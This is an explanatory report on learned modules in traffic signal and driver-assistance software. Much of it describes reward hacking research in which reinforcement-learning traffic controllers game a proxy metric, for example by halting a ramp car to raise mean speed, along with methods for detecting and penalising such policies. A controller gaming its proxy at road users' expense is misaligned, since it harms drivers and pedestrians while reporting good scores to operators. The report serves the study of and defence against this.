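# Unintended harms from machine learning built into traffic control and vehicle software

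## Where is machine learning built into traffic and vehicle control software?

Traffic signals, electronic speed-limit signs and the braking and steering aids in modern cars all run on control software, meaning software whose output directly changes what a signal, sign or vehicle does. Engineers have traditionally written this software as rules and formulas, but some of it now also contains learned modules, which get their behaviour from fitting to data or to a simulation rather than from written rules. A learned module can be a small part of the software. A roadside camera that counts waiting cyclists for a signal controller contains one, and the function that brakes a car before a collision may also contain one.

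This report covers accidental harms, such as a pedestrian waiting too long to cross, a signal plan diverting traffic onto a residential street, or a car braking hard for a shadow. A machine learning module's place in the chain of control mostly determines which of these harms it can cause.

### From the detector to the signal head

Detectors at a signalled junction sense vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and send that data to the controller, a computer usually housed in a roadside cabinet. *How do traffic signals work?*, a page for residents published by Jefferson County, Colorado, lists electromagnetic loops in the pavement, radar, video and thermal cameras as the common types of detector. Engineers programme the controller with minimum and maximum green times, pedestrian walk times and a cycle length, which is the time for one full turn through all the movements at the junction. The controller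 works through the cycle in signal phases. A signal phase is a set of movements that receive green together, and the US Federal Highway Administration's definition also includes the yellow and the short red clearance that follow.

Load switches sit between the controller and the lamps in the signal head, and turn the power to each lamp on and off. A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks the switches' output and forces the junction into a safe state if conflicting greens appear. According to the U.S. Access Board, newer American cabinets instead use a malfunction management unit, which checks the same voltages and also exchanges data with the controller.

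Many cities also use a central computer that collects detector data from a whole district and sends signal timings back to the junctions. The Department for Transport's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) describes how the British version did this over dedicated telephone lines, and how the roadside equipment signalled back that it had accepted an instruction or had a fault.

In a traffic signal system, a learned module can turn a detector's camera image into a reading such as "one cyclist waiting", forecast traffic for the central computer, or set the signal timings itself. The conflict monitor is downstream of all three.

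### Rules, optimisers and learned modules

Most signals that respond to traffic contain no machine learning, though people can easily mistake a good conventional optimiser for a learned one.

The simplest signal control is a fixed rule. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes the fixed-time plans of its day, which list when each signal turns green and red within a common cycle of 40 to 120 seconds. An engineer calculates each plan in advance from average flows and leaves it running for anything from 15 minutes to several hours. Actuated control also follows a rule that somebody wrote, but it is a little more responsive because a vehicle on the detector prolongs the green, up to a set maximum.

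Conventional optimisation adds a formula for how well the traffic is doing and a search for timings that improve it. SCOOT (the name stands for Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) is the standard British example. Its detectors sit at the upstream end of each street, and their counts build up a "cyclic flow profile", a histogram of how traffic arrives over one signal cycle. The software knows roughly how long a vehicle takes from the detector to the stop line. Vehicles due on red join a predicted queue; on green the queue drains at a preset rate. The optimiser then tries small changes against this model and carries out those that it predicts will help. The Department for Transport's leaflet gives the step sizes:

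- At every change of lights, the software may move the change earlier or later by 1 to 4 seconds.
- Once per cycle, it may shift a junction's timing relative to its neighbours by 4 seconds.
- Every five minutes, or every two and a half when cycle times are rising fast, it may lengthen or shorten the cycle for the whole district, aiming to keep the critical junction at 90% of capacity.

After traffic surveys at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, Hunt and colleagues concluded that SCOOT cut vehicle delay by about 12% on average compared with up-to-date fixed signal plans.

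The Australian counterpart, SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), adjusts the same quantities by a different formula. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* explains that detectors report vehicle counts and traffic density at the end of every green period, and the central computer then resets the green times, the cycle and the offsets between junctions. According to *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an article from the Australian traffic planners' institute (AITPM), the goal is an equal degree of saturation on conflicting approaches, which means that each approach should use about the same proportion of its green time.

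SCOOT is also data-driven, in that it refreshes its flow profiles all day and installers calibrate its model to the streets. But people wrote its formula and its search, and an engineer who has the settings can in principle work out why a particular green grew by four seconds. The term "adaptive signal control" doesn't distinguish such systems from ones that use machine learning, because it covers any timing that changes with measured traffic, whether a fixed formula or a learned module changes it.

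Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between an optimiser's true objective and its proxy objective. The true objective is what the people responsible want the system to achieve, such as getting everyone across a city junction safely and without an unreasonable wait. No detector measures this, so the system is built to improve a measurable quantity, the proxy objective. SCOOT's proxy is a performance index, which PIARC, the world road association, describes as typically the sum of average queue length and number of stops across the network. Traffic managers have long known that the two objectives can differ, and SCOOT lets them correct the proxy by hand by weighting particular streets, such as those with many buses.

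Developers train a learned module in one of two main ways. In supervised learning, they show it labelled examples, such as images with the cyclists marked, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. In reinforcement learning, they train a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At a simulated junction, for example, the reward at each step might be minus the number of stationary vehicles. The program observes the queues, holds or changes the lights and receives its reward, then repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

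That training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. A policy for this junction might change the lights when nine cars are waiting on the side road and two are approaching on the main road. At each time *t*, the policy π uses the observation to choose an action, and the controller receives a reward *r*ₜ. Training searches for the π with the largest expected total *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, usually counting later rewards a little less. In modern systems π is typically a neural network, so the "nine cars against two" rule is spread across the network's numerical weights rather than written as a line of code.

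### Which products contain a learned module

Learned detection is already an ordinary commercial product. VivaCity, a British company, sells camera sensors whose software classifies road users. Traffic Technology Today's *VivaCity launches new multimodal AI signal control technology* describes the sensors as an alternative to induction loops that works with signal controllers from Yunex, Swarco and Telent. ITS UK's *Making the most of VivaCity sensors*, a notice for a training session, calls one such use "loop emulation", meaning that the camera stands in for the loop. The controller can stay unchanged, so a junction that runs entirely on written rules may still depend on machine learning to detect road users.

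Forecasting is the newest and least documented addition. In September 2025, TRL Software, the developer of SCOOT, launched a version called SCOOT 8 AI (Norman, 2025, *TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system*). The company says that it forecasts traffic up to 30 minutes ahead, adjusts the signals accordingly and shortens journeys by up to 15% compared with current systems. The launch announcement does not disclose the type of model or its training data, or make clear how far a forecast can change the timings that the older optimisers would have chosen. According to the company's product page, *SCOOT®*, over 350 towns and cities use SCOOT, but that count covers SCOOT as a whole, so it does not show how many use the learned forecast.

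The best-documented British attempt to have a learned policy set signal timings directly is again VivaCity's. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company's own account, published by Highways News in 2021, describes training policies by reinforcement learning in a microsimulation, a computer model that moves every vehicle individually, calibrated with the company's sensor data. One trained policy then ran five real junctions on the Manchester–Salford border. VivaCity reported 45% less waiting than vehicle-actuated control across six simulated junctions, and 30% shorter journeys on key routes in early results from the street. A later pilot in Cambridge had more modest results. Connecting Cambridgeshire, the county's digital programme, reports that the system managed motor traffic about as well as MOVA, the existing conventional optimiser for single junctions, and detected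 pedestrians and cyclists better.

VivaCity now markets its signal control separately from its detectors. Its *AI powered signal control* describes algorithms that the company's engineers developed using simulated traffic. During the Manchester work, though, an official of the local transport authority cautioned in CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go* that the product "remains in development".

Researchers are also cautious. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that almost all earlier studies simplified the signal plans, leaving the method mostly untested on realistic, coordinated signals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that its controller cut average delay by 11–32% compared with optimised actuated control at one simulated junction, but it still lists obstacles to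 field use, including too little testing under changing demand. Some prototypes merge the layers. Aston University's *AI traffic light system could make traffic jams distant memory* (2022) presents a research system that uses reinforcement learning to turn live camera footage into signal changes.

By contrast, the documents on SCATS, which the New South Wales government owns, suggest that it is still a conventional optimiser. A brochure from SCATS (2025) describes new dashboards, data tools and trials of vehicle-to-signal messages, but mentions AI algorithms only as something that data from connected vehicles might one day make possible. A presentation to SCATS users lists reinforcement learning under further work.

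The label "AI" doesn't always indicate whether the software controls traffic signals. Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* (2025) reports a claim by the supplier, Flow Labs, that this is the largest live statewide deployment in the United States. The deployment's stated purpose is to help traffic engineers improve signal operations, which could mean that the software sets green times or that it draws charts for the engineers who set them.

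Variable speed limit systems use electronic signs to change the limit with traffic conditions. Most of those in the field follow written rules, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper documents an exception, the team's own system near Nashville, which uses machine learning.

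### From the camera to the brake

Driver assistance covers the vehicle functions that warn, brake, steer or limit speed while a person remains the driver. The processing steps are similar to those used in traffic control at a junction. A camera, often with radar, monitors the road. Perception software identifies objects in the sensor data and estimates their positions and speeds. A decision stage determines whether any object is a hazard and how quickly the car should slow down. A low-level controller then converts that deceleration into brake pressure.

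*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) shows that a neural network can be used at nearly every one of these points. Early automated vehicles used rule-based controllers, which developers tuned by hand after simulation and road tests. In later designs, a network often outputs a desired acceleration, which a classical low-level controller carries out. In others, a network learns to map images directly to steering commands.

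As early as 1989, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer from camera images and a human driver's steering. A much larger network from the chip maker NVIDIA later drove ten miles of highway without intervention, not counting lane changes and turns. By the time of the survey, suppliers were selling car chips, such as Mobileye's EyeQ5, with dedicated circuits for machine-learning algorithms.

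The survey covers research, so it shows where a neural network can be used but not which cars on sale use one. Still, it shows that knowing whether the braking rule is learned is often not enough, because a fixed rule can depend on a network's output. The rule may be simple arithmetic, such as dividing distance by closing speed and comparing the result with a threshold. If the distance comes from a network that mistook a bridge for a lorry, the car will brake unnecessarily even though the arithmetic is correct.

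### Why hardly anyone calls it AI

Vendors of signal software use the term "AI", lately even in product names, but buyers' documents tend to leave it out. TRL Software's *Intelligent urban traffic control for a multi-modal, connected future* (2026) presents SCOOT 8AI as urban traffic control and lists the standards it meets, including a functional specification from 1983 and a signal controller specification from 2005. Connecticut Department of Transportation's *Functional Specifications for Traffic Control Equipment*, which governed bids from 2020 to 2023, covers controllers, cabinets, malfunction monitors and loop detectors. The City of Alexandria's project page describes its new adaptive signal system as a construction project, with a contractor laying conduit and pulling cable.

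Buyers also tend to get machine learning as an upgrade to a system they already have. TRL Software advertises that its new version fits existing infrastructure and protects earlier investments. Vivacity Labs promises in the British government's purchasing catalogue that it can add new features to *Smart Signal Control* remotely. This is convenient, but it also means that a junction's behaviour may change with no visible work on the street.

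The people on the receiving end have little occasion to notice. A road authority chooses the signal software and a car maker chooses the braking software. The driver may know the name of a feature. The pedestrian at the kerb, or the driver behind the car that brakes, has chosen nothing and sees only a red light or a pair of brake lamps. (Whether the law counts such software as an "AI system" is a separate matter from what anyone calls it.)

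The controller can harm these people in three ways. It may optimise the wrong target because its proxy objective leaves out something that matters. It may improve everything it measures by shifting harm to other streets or road users that it doesn't measure. Or it may misread road conditions and respond appropriately to the conditions it detected rather than the real ones. Conventional optimisers can fail in the same ways, since they also have proxies, limits on what they measure and faulty detectors. Learning changes how aggressively the software can optimise a flawed target and how difficult it is to find out afterwards why it acted as it did.

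## How can a controller hit its target and still harm people?

A controller can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still leave people worse off if they trained it on a poor proxy for their true objective. The controller then scores well on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective, which researchers call reward hacking. This can be hard to notice because nothing has broken and the number that operators watch is going up.

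The best-known traffic example is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately gave simulated controllers faulty rewards, then made the controllers more capable and measured how well they met the true objective.

### The car that never merges

The experiment simulates a highway with an on-ramp in Flow, a research tool that extends SUMO, a popular microsimulation. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for human driving. Under this model, each car drives as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A learned policy drives the few remaining cars.

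Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy. It sets the acceleration of each car it controls, based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind.

The true objective in this experiment is short commutes with little acceleration, since hard acceleration wastes fuel. The proxy objective replaces commute time with the mean speed of all cars. The substitution seems harmless because on most roads people who drive faster also arrive sooner.

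Small neural networks learned a sensible policy in which the ramp car merged and the highway traffic slowed slightly to let it in. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and keep it there. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down for it, so the mean speed rose. The mean commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

An example with invented numbers shows how stopping a car can raise the mean speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second, so the mean speed is 27. If the controller holds the ramp car at 0, the other 20 can travel at 30, and the mean is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6. Holding the car improves the controller's score by about 6%, but that car never completes its journey.

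This only works because the highway cars outnumber the ramp car by enough. With nine highway cars at the same speeds, the mean would be 27 whether or not the car merged, and with fewer, the policy would score better by letting it merge.

Stopping the ramp car can raise mean speed but increase total commute time. Over one kilometre, a car takes about 37 seconds at 27 metres per second and 33 seconds at 30, so stopping the ramp car saves the 20 highway drivers a total of about 74 seconds. If the ramp car loses more than that, the group is worse off. The two measures can differ because a car's speed can't fall below zero, but its journey can take any length of time. At any moment, a stopped car lowers the mean speed by the same amount whether it has been waiting for a second or an hour.

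On a real road, the measurement could make the controller look even better. A detector on the highway registers only the cars that pass it, so it would leave the stopped car out of the average instead of counting it as a zero, and the measured mean would be 30.

### Three kinds of faulty proxy

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds.

Misweighting occurs when a proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. If people want both short commutes and low emissions, a proxy that penalizes acceleration too lightly will tend to produce fast, wasteful driving. SCOOT's street weightings are a manual way to correct this kind of fault.

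The second kind, which the paper calls ontological, amounts to choosing the wrong concept. The proxy measures something that people confuse with the goal. "Less congestion" could mean shorter journeys or higher speeds, and the merge experiment shows that these can be very different.

The third kind is wrong scope, where the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much, and this pushes congestion onto local streets.

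These categories overlap a little. For example, the proxy in the paper's pandemic simulation omits the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues class this as a wrong concept, but one could equally call it misweighting with a weight of zero. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. Changing a number can fix a bad weight, but fixing the scope may require buying more detectors.

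They tried four faulty proxies in traffic, using the merge and a second simulated road where four lanes narrow to two and then to one:

| Fault | What the proxy did | Did the true score fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Misweighting | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong concept | Used mean speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
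| Wrong scope | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine faulty proxies across the paper's four environments (traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) were harmful, and in four of those five the harm set in abruptly.

The experiments by Pan and colleagues show that a controller can cause harm by optimizing a faulty proxy, even one that sounds reasonable. They don't measure how often real traffic controllers go wrong, because the researchers built all nine proxies to be faulty and chose the environments for variety and complexity rather than as a sample of systems in use. The traffic results come from small simulated roads and measure harm as delay, acceleration and lane changes, so they provide no evidence about crashes or injuries.

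The count also depends on which objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment, so the larger networks did "harm" by giving safer but more expensive treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, making health the true objective and cost the proxy. Either choice is defensible, but someone has to make it, and someone also has to choose the true objective for a road.

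Not every faulty proxy does damage. In one of the Atari tests, Pan and colleagues rewarded the player's plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. More capable players survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored higher anyway. (A few instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

### Why a stronger optimiser can do more harm

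A more capable controller can be less safe when its target is a faulty proxy, because the extra capability goes into improving its score on that proxy.

Pan and colleagues tested this mainly by changing the size of the neural network. They varied the number of adjustable weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment, and trained each network on the same proxy. In the harmful cases, larger networks tended to get higher proxy scores but lower true scores.

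The fall was often sudden. A capability threshold is a point at which a stronger optimiser abruptly changes its behaviour. In the merge experiment, networks above a certain size stop the car, while smaller ones let it merge. (The paper calls this a "phase transition", which could be confused with signal phases.) A developer who tested a series of small networks would see the proxy score improving and the car merging every time, with no sign that the next size up would behave differently.

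When a supplier upgrades a learned module in place, an approval test on the old version is weak evidence about a more capable new version, even if the supplier hasn't changed the reward.

The experiments don't show why the threshold falls where it does. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies that training can effectively search, and a larger network widens that range. But stopping a car is a simple manoeuvre, so it is somewhat surprising that only the larger networks learned it. They also caution that a larger network isn't always more capable, so they tried other ways of strengthening the controller.

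The researchers also varied action resolution. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller while keeping the network the same size. Finer control left the proxy score roughly unchanged and lowered the true score. This result is arguably more worrying than the one for network size, since an operator who watched only the proxy would see almost no change. A supplier could also easily sell more precise control as a pure improvement.

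Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game. With a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true score improved at first and then got worse. The paper's tally counts this proxy as harmless because the tally is based on what happened as the networks grew. A proxy that passes a test on one kind of capability can evidently still fail on another.

Other researchers have since reproduced the blocked ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a fairly large network, with four layers of 512 units, to maximize mean speed in the same merge simulation. It also stopped the car on the ramp and blocked the cars behind it. This confirms that the result wasn't a fluke of one set of training runs, but the test wasn't fully independent because they used the same simulator and some of the same training settings. They changed other settings to make sure that reward hacking would occur,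 because they wanted to study how to prevent it.

### Can software spot the bad policy?

In traffic, operators may observe the true objective only occasionally or never, so they cannot always rely on measuring it and stopping the controller when it falls. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could recognise a harmful policy from its behaviour alone.

The detector starts with a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding. For the mean-speed merge, this was a tiny network with a single layer of four units. The detector then runs an unknown policy through the simulation five times. Every ten steps, it compares the accelerations that each policy would be likely to choose in the situation the unknown policy has reached. If these choices would often differ, the detector gives the unknown policy a high anomaly score.

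One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true score with the other policies' true scores, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. They judged each detector by the probability that it would give a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one. A perfect detector would get 100%, and random guessing would get 50%.

On the narrowing road, the best two of the three detectors reached 89%. On the mean-speed merge, the same two scored 53% and 55%, barely better than guessing. The third detector, which used the spread of the differences over a run instead of their average, did better on the merge, at 71%, but worse on the narrowing road, at 74%. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five test cases. The percentages are rough because the samples were small (the merge test had 23 policies, seven of them problematic).

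A developer who didn't already know what kind of fault to expect would have had no good way to choose among the three detectors. These were first attempts, and better detectors may well be possible. But Pan and colleagues point out a further problem with using a detector during training: it would reward policies for exploiting flaws in the detector as well as for raising the proxy.

### Why a good correlation isn't enough

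People usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they care about. On real roads, higher speeds and shorter journeys go together, but that doesn't justify making mean speed a controller's target.

A survey of ordinary traffic on a one-kilometre road might find, again with invented numbers, that cars average 30 metres per second in light traffic and take 33 seconds. In busy traffic they average 20 and take 50 seconds, and in a jam they average 10 and take 100. Across the whole survey, speed predicts journey time very well. But the survey includes no car that has stood on the ramp for an hour, because drivers don't do that. Training the policy for the highest possible speed leads it to keep cars standing on the ramp, a situation on which the survey has no data.

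Pan and colleagues checked whether a weak correlation between the proxy and true scores could explain their results. For each network, they took one version from very early in training and another that had reached the highest proxy score, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation. In most cases it was clearly positive, and reward hacking happened anyway. The correlation was lower in the trained version than in the early one, which fits the idea that optimisation weakens it.

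The exception was the merge with mean speed, where the correlation was negative. By this measure mean speed was a bad proxy from the outset, and critics could fairly say that the paper's most striking example is also its easiest. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in the same merge simulation. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues measured the networks' own driving, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured the driving of a policy that imitates human drivers. The second is closer to what a traffic engineer would look at when choosing a proxy, since the engineer has only ordinary traffic to go on.

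### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this observation into a formal definition that starts from a reference policy, π₀, which represents ordinary behaviour. In the traffic test, π₀ imitates human driving.

Let *P* be the proxy reward and *T* the true reward for taking a particular action in a particular situation. *J*(π, *P*) is the average proxy reward that a policy π collects, and *J*(π, *T*) is its average true reward, with later rewards counting slightly less in both. *P* is a correlated proxy if, over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy,

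*r* = average of [(*P* − *J*(π₀, *P*)) / σ*ₚ*] × [(*T* − *J*(π₀, *T*)) / σ*ₜ*] > 0

Here σ*ₚ* and σ*ₜ* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, so *r* is the ordinary correlation coefficient. An *r* of 1 means the two rewards always rise and fall together, and an *r* near 0 means they have almost no linear relationship.

Reward hacking then occurs when training optimises a policy π for *P* and the result is worse than the reference policy by the true measure:

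*J*(π, *T*) < *J*(π₀, *T*)

The first condition rules out absurd proxies. Training a controller to make journeys as long as possible would be a bad idea, but it wouldn't be reward hacking if journeys then got longer. The second condition sets a threshold so that a merely mediocre result doesn't count as reward hacking. Under an earlier, stricter definition that Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, a proxy is safe only if it is the true objective on a different scale, and practically no real proxy could meet that standard.

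The definition is limited because it takes the reference policy as the standard. If a city's existing signals already make pedestrians wait too long, a new controller that makes them wait just as long doesn't count as reward hacking.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

If the correlation holds only for ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to keep the controller close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty during training. The policy should maximise

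*J*(π, *P*) − λ√χ², where λ = σ*ₚ*√(1 − *r*²)

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy departs from the reference policy. For each combination of situation and action, let *p* be the share of time the reference policy spends on it and *q* the share the new policy spends on it. χ² is the sum of *q*²/*p* over all combinations, minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does.

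Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ramp car stands still 1% of the time under the reference policy. If it stands still 2% of the time under a new policy, χ² is about 0.01. If it stands still half the time, χ² is about 24. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalties are roughly 0.04 and 2.1 standard deviations of the proxy reward. A tiny improvement in mean speed could offset the first penalty, but offsetting the second would take an enormous improvement.

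The formula also sets a larger penalty for a weaker proxy. The factor √(1 − *r*²) is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so the policy must stay closer to ordinary behaviour when the correlation is lower.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with this approach, if the new policy's proxy score exceeds the reference policy's by more than the penalty, its true score must also be higher. The proof assumes that the developer knows *r* and that the new policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. Training may still fail to find such an improvement, and in some cases the safest available policy is the one the developer started with.

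In the merge simulation, the results were dramatic. The true score is negative because it counts commute time as a cost, so a score closer to zero is better. The reference policy scored −2,280. A policy trained on mean speed without a penalty scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. With the best penalty, the score was −1,150, half the cost of ordinary driving. A policy trained directly on the true objective, which would be impossible in practice if nobody can measure it, scored −930. (All of these are medians of five training runs.)

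The score also changed abruptly with the strength of the penalty. At the three weakest settings, the policy scored between −54,000 and −60,000, so the penalty made almost no difference. Doubling the third setting raised the median score to −1,350, but the five runs varied so widely that at least one must still have failed badly. Doubling it again gave the best result, with little variation. Stronger penalties gradually lowered the score because they kept the policy closer to ordinary driving than necessary.

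Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best setting using the true score, which a real developer wouldn't have, so the headline figure is somewhat optimistic. Their formula would still have worked reasonably well without that score. For any correlation below about 0.87, it gives a strength between the two highest they tried, which scored −1,380 and −1,850, both better than ordinary driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty, which compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in each situation and ignores how often each situation comes up. The detectors in the earlier paper worked in a similar way. They prove that such a penalty can't guarantee an improvement, since small differences in action can add up and lead a policy into quite new situations. In the merge simulation, however, it did nearly as well as the original penalty, with a score of −1,290. The original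 penalty's theoretical advantage was much clearer in their insulin simulation, where the simpler one failed to beat the reference policy.

### Training for the worst case

The penalty still depends on a single proxy and a single estimate of how good that proxy is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about the true objective. Many different true objectives could have the same correlation with mean speed. One might depend mostly on commute time, another on the gaps between cars. The paper's method considers every possible true objective with correlation *r* to the proxy, finds the one on which the current policy scores worst, and trains the policy to do better on it. It then repeats the process.

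This sounds like an endless search, but Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case. Let *g* be the policy's gain in proxy score over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The policy should maximise

*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

The formula uses the same quantities as before. The main change is that it subtracts *g*² from χ², so a departure from ordinary behaviour is penalised less if it shows up as a gain in the proxy. Setting either this expression or the earlier guarantee to zero gives the same condition, *g* = √(1 − *r*²) × √χ². Both methods therefore identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, but they rank policies differently, which changes what training finds.

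Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method gave too little training to the neural network that estimates χ². Both methods need this second network, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, because nobody can calculate χ² directly for a complicated simulation. Because of the undertraining, the earlier method's penalised policy still spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the reference policy apparently never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

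Their results for the merge simulation compare four versions. The true score again counts costs, and the reference policy scored −1,004. The worst-case score assumes a correlation of 0.3 and is in standard deviations, with zero meaning no worse than the reference policy:

| Training method | True score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier penalty | −666 | −19,600 |
| Earlier penalty, second network trained for longer | −799 | −13,500 |
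| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 |
| Worst-case training with a restricted set of objectives | −675 | −11,900 |

(These scores aren't comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, since the reference policies scored differently in the two papers.)

Worst-case training reduced the possible damage by a factor of about 70, but it gave up about a quarter of the improvement in the true score that the earlier penalty had achieved. Which is better depends on how much one trusts the stated true objective. If only commute time, acceleration and the gaps between cars matter, in the proportions the researchers chose, the earlier penalty is better. The worst-case score is a precaution against being wrong about that. It is also very pessimistic, because the set of possible true objectives includes some that no sensible person would hold.

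The restricted version tries to address this by considering only objectives that are weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead. It recovered almost all of the lost improvement, and Liu and colleagues found that it had the best worst-case score within that smaller set. But across the full set of objectives, its worst case was nearly as bad as the earlier method's.

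Restricting the objectives also helps with diagnosis. For any trained policy, the calculation shows which weights would make it look worst. For the policy from worst-case training, nearly all of the weight went to the gap between cars, which the proxy had weighted only a tenth as heavily as speed. A developer could use this as a hint about where to look first for a fault in the reward.

The main difficulty is choosing *r*. Liu and colleagues selected 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case score, a criterion that doesn't require knowing the true score. But across eight values from 0.1 to 0.8, worst-case training beat the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.5 it scored −1,034, slightly worse than ordinary driving, and at 0.7 it scored −1,399. The earlier penalty beat the reference policy at six of the eight values. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing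 better is available.

A road authority might be able to estimate *r* instead of guessing it, by surveying journey times once under its existing control and comparing them with the speeds its detectors recorded. This would be much cheaper than measuring every journey all the time. The survey would have to include the drivers on the ramp, though, or the estimate would leave them out, as the proxy does.

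## Who waits when traffic signals are tuned to vehicle delay?

Most adaptive signals, learned or conventional, are designed to reduce some measure of total vehicle waiting time. That total can fall while a few people wait much longer. For example, a controller might hold one driver on a side street for ten minutes to keep the main road moving. The total also may not include pedestrians' waiting time.

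### The usual objectives

The simplest objective is queue length, which gives the reward

*r*ₜ = −*Q*(*t*)

where *Q*(*t*) is the number of vehicles queuing on all approaches at time *t*. Zhang, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Re-service in Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, use a variant that adds up the queue lengths in all lanes and divides them by the detectors' range, which is 250 metres in their simulation. Cars that queue beyond that range don't lower the reward.

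Total delay adds up each vehicle's waiting time instead:

*D* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Surtrac, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, controls traffic signals in Pittsburgh. *Coping with Real World Challenges in Real Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) explains that a scheduler at each junction looks for the series of greens that minimises the total delay of the vehicles passing through. Although people often describe Surtrac as AI or machine learning, this scheduler is a conventional optimiser.

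Queue length and total delay sound like different goals, but a queue added up over time is total delay. Each waiting car adds one to *Q* every second, so in one-second steps

*Q*(1) + *Q*(2) + *Q*(3) + … = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

One car that waits 600 seconds adds as much to this sum as sixty cars that wait 10 seconds each. The two outcomes score the same under both objectives, even though one driver bears all of the delay in the first.

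The third common objective is pressure, the queue upstream of a junction minus the queue downstream. For traffic going from road *l* to road *m*, let *x*(*l*,*m*) be the number of vehicles waiting. Their weight is

*w*(*l*,*m*) = *x*(*l*,*m*) − Σₙ *r*(*m*,*n*) × *x*(*m*,*n*)

where *r*(*m*,*n*) is the share of drivers on road *m* who then turn into road *n*. The pressure of a signal phase is the sum of the weights of its movements, each multiplied by the rate at which vehicles can flow through on green. A max-pressure controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. If 12 cars are waiting on the main road with 4 queuing on the next block, and one car is waiting on a side street that leads to an empty road, the weights are 8 and 1, and the main road gets the green.

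Max-pressure control is a fixed formula that traffic researchers borrowed from radio networks, though some developers also use pressure as the reward for a learned controller. The formula's attraction is a mathematical guarantee that queues won't grow without limit at any level of demand the network can serve, as Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*. The proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues and that each turning movement has its own queue. The guarantee also doesn't include a maximum wait, so one car could wait forever on a side street as long as the queue there didn't keep growing.

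*Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) divides each queue by the number of vehicles the road can hold, so 3 cars on a street with room for 10 count for more (0.3) than 12 cars on a road with room for 60 (0.2). The aim is to stop queues from spilling back into the previous junction, but this also favours short side streets.

### How a side street can starve

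A movement starves when its vehicles are waiting for a green that doesn't come. Minimising total delay can cause this because traffic loses time at every change of lights.

Suppose, with invented traffic figures, that a main road can carry 60 cars a minute through a junction and 54 are arriving. One car is waiting on the side street. If the signal has two five-second yellows and a five-second minimum green, as in the simulation by Zhang, Gunter and colleagues, the controller must stop the main road for 15 seconds to let that car out. Meanwhile, 13.5 cars queue on the main road. When its green returns, the queue shrinks by only six cars a minute, so it takes another 135 seconds to clear. The total delay is the area of a triangle, ½ × 13.5 × 150, or about 1,010 vehicle-seconds.

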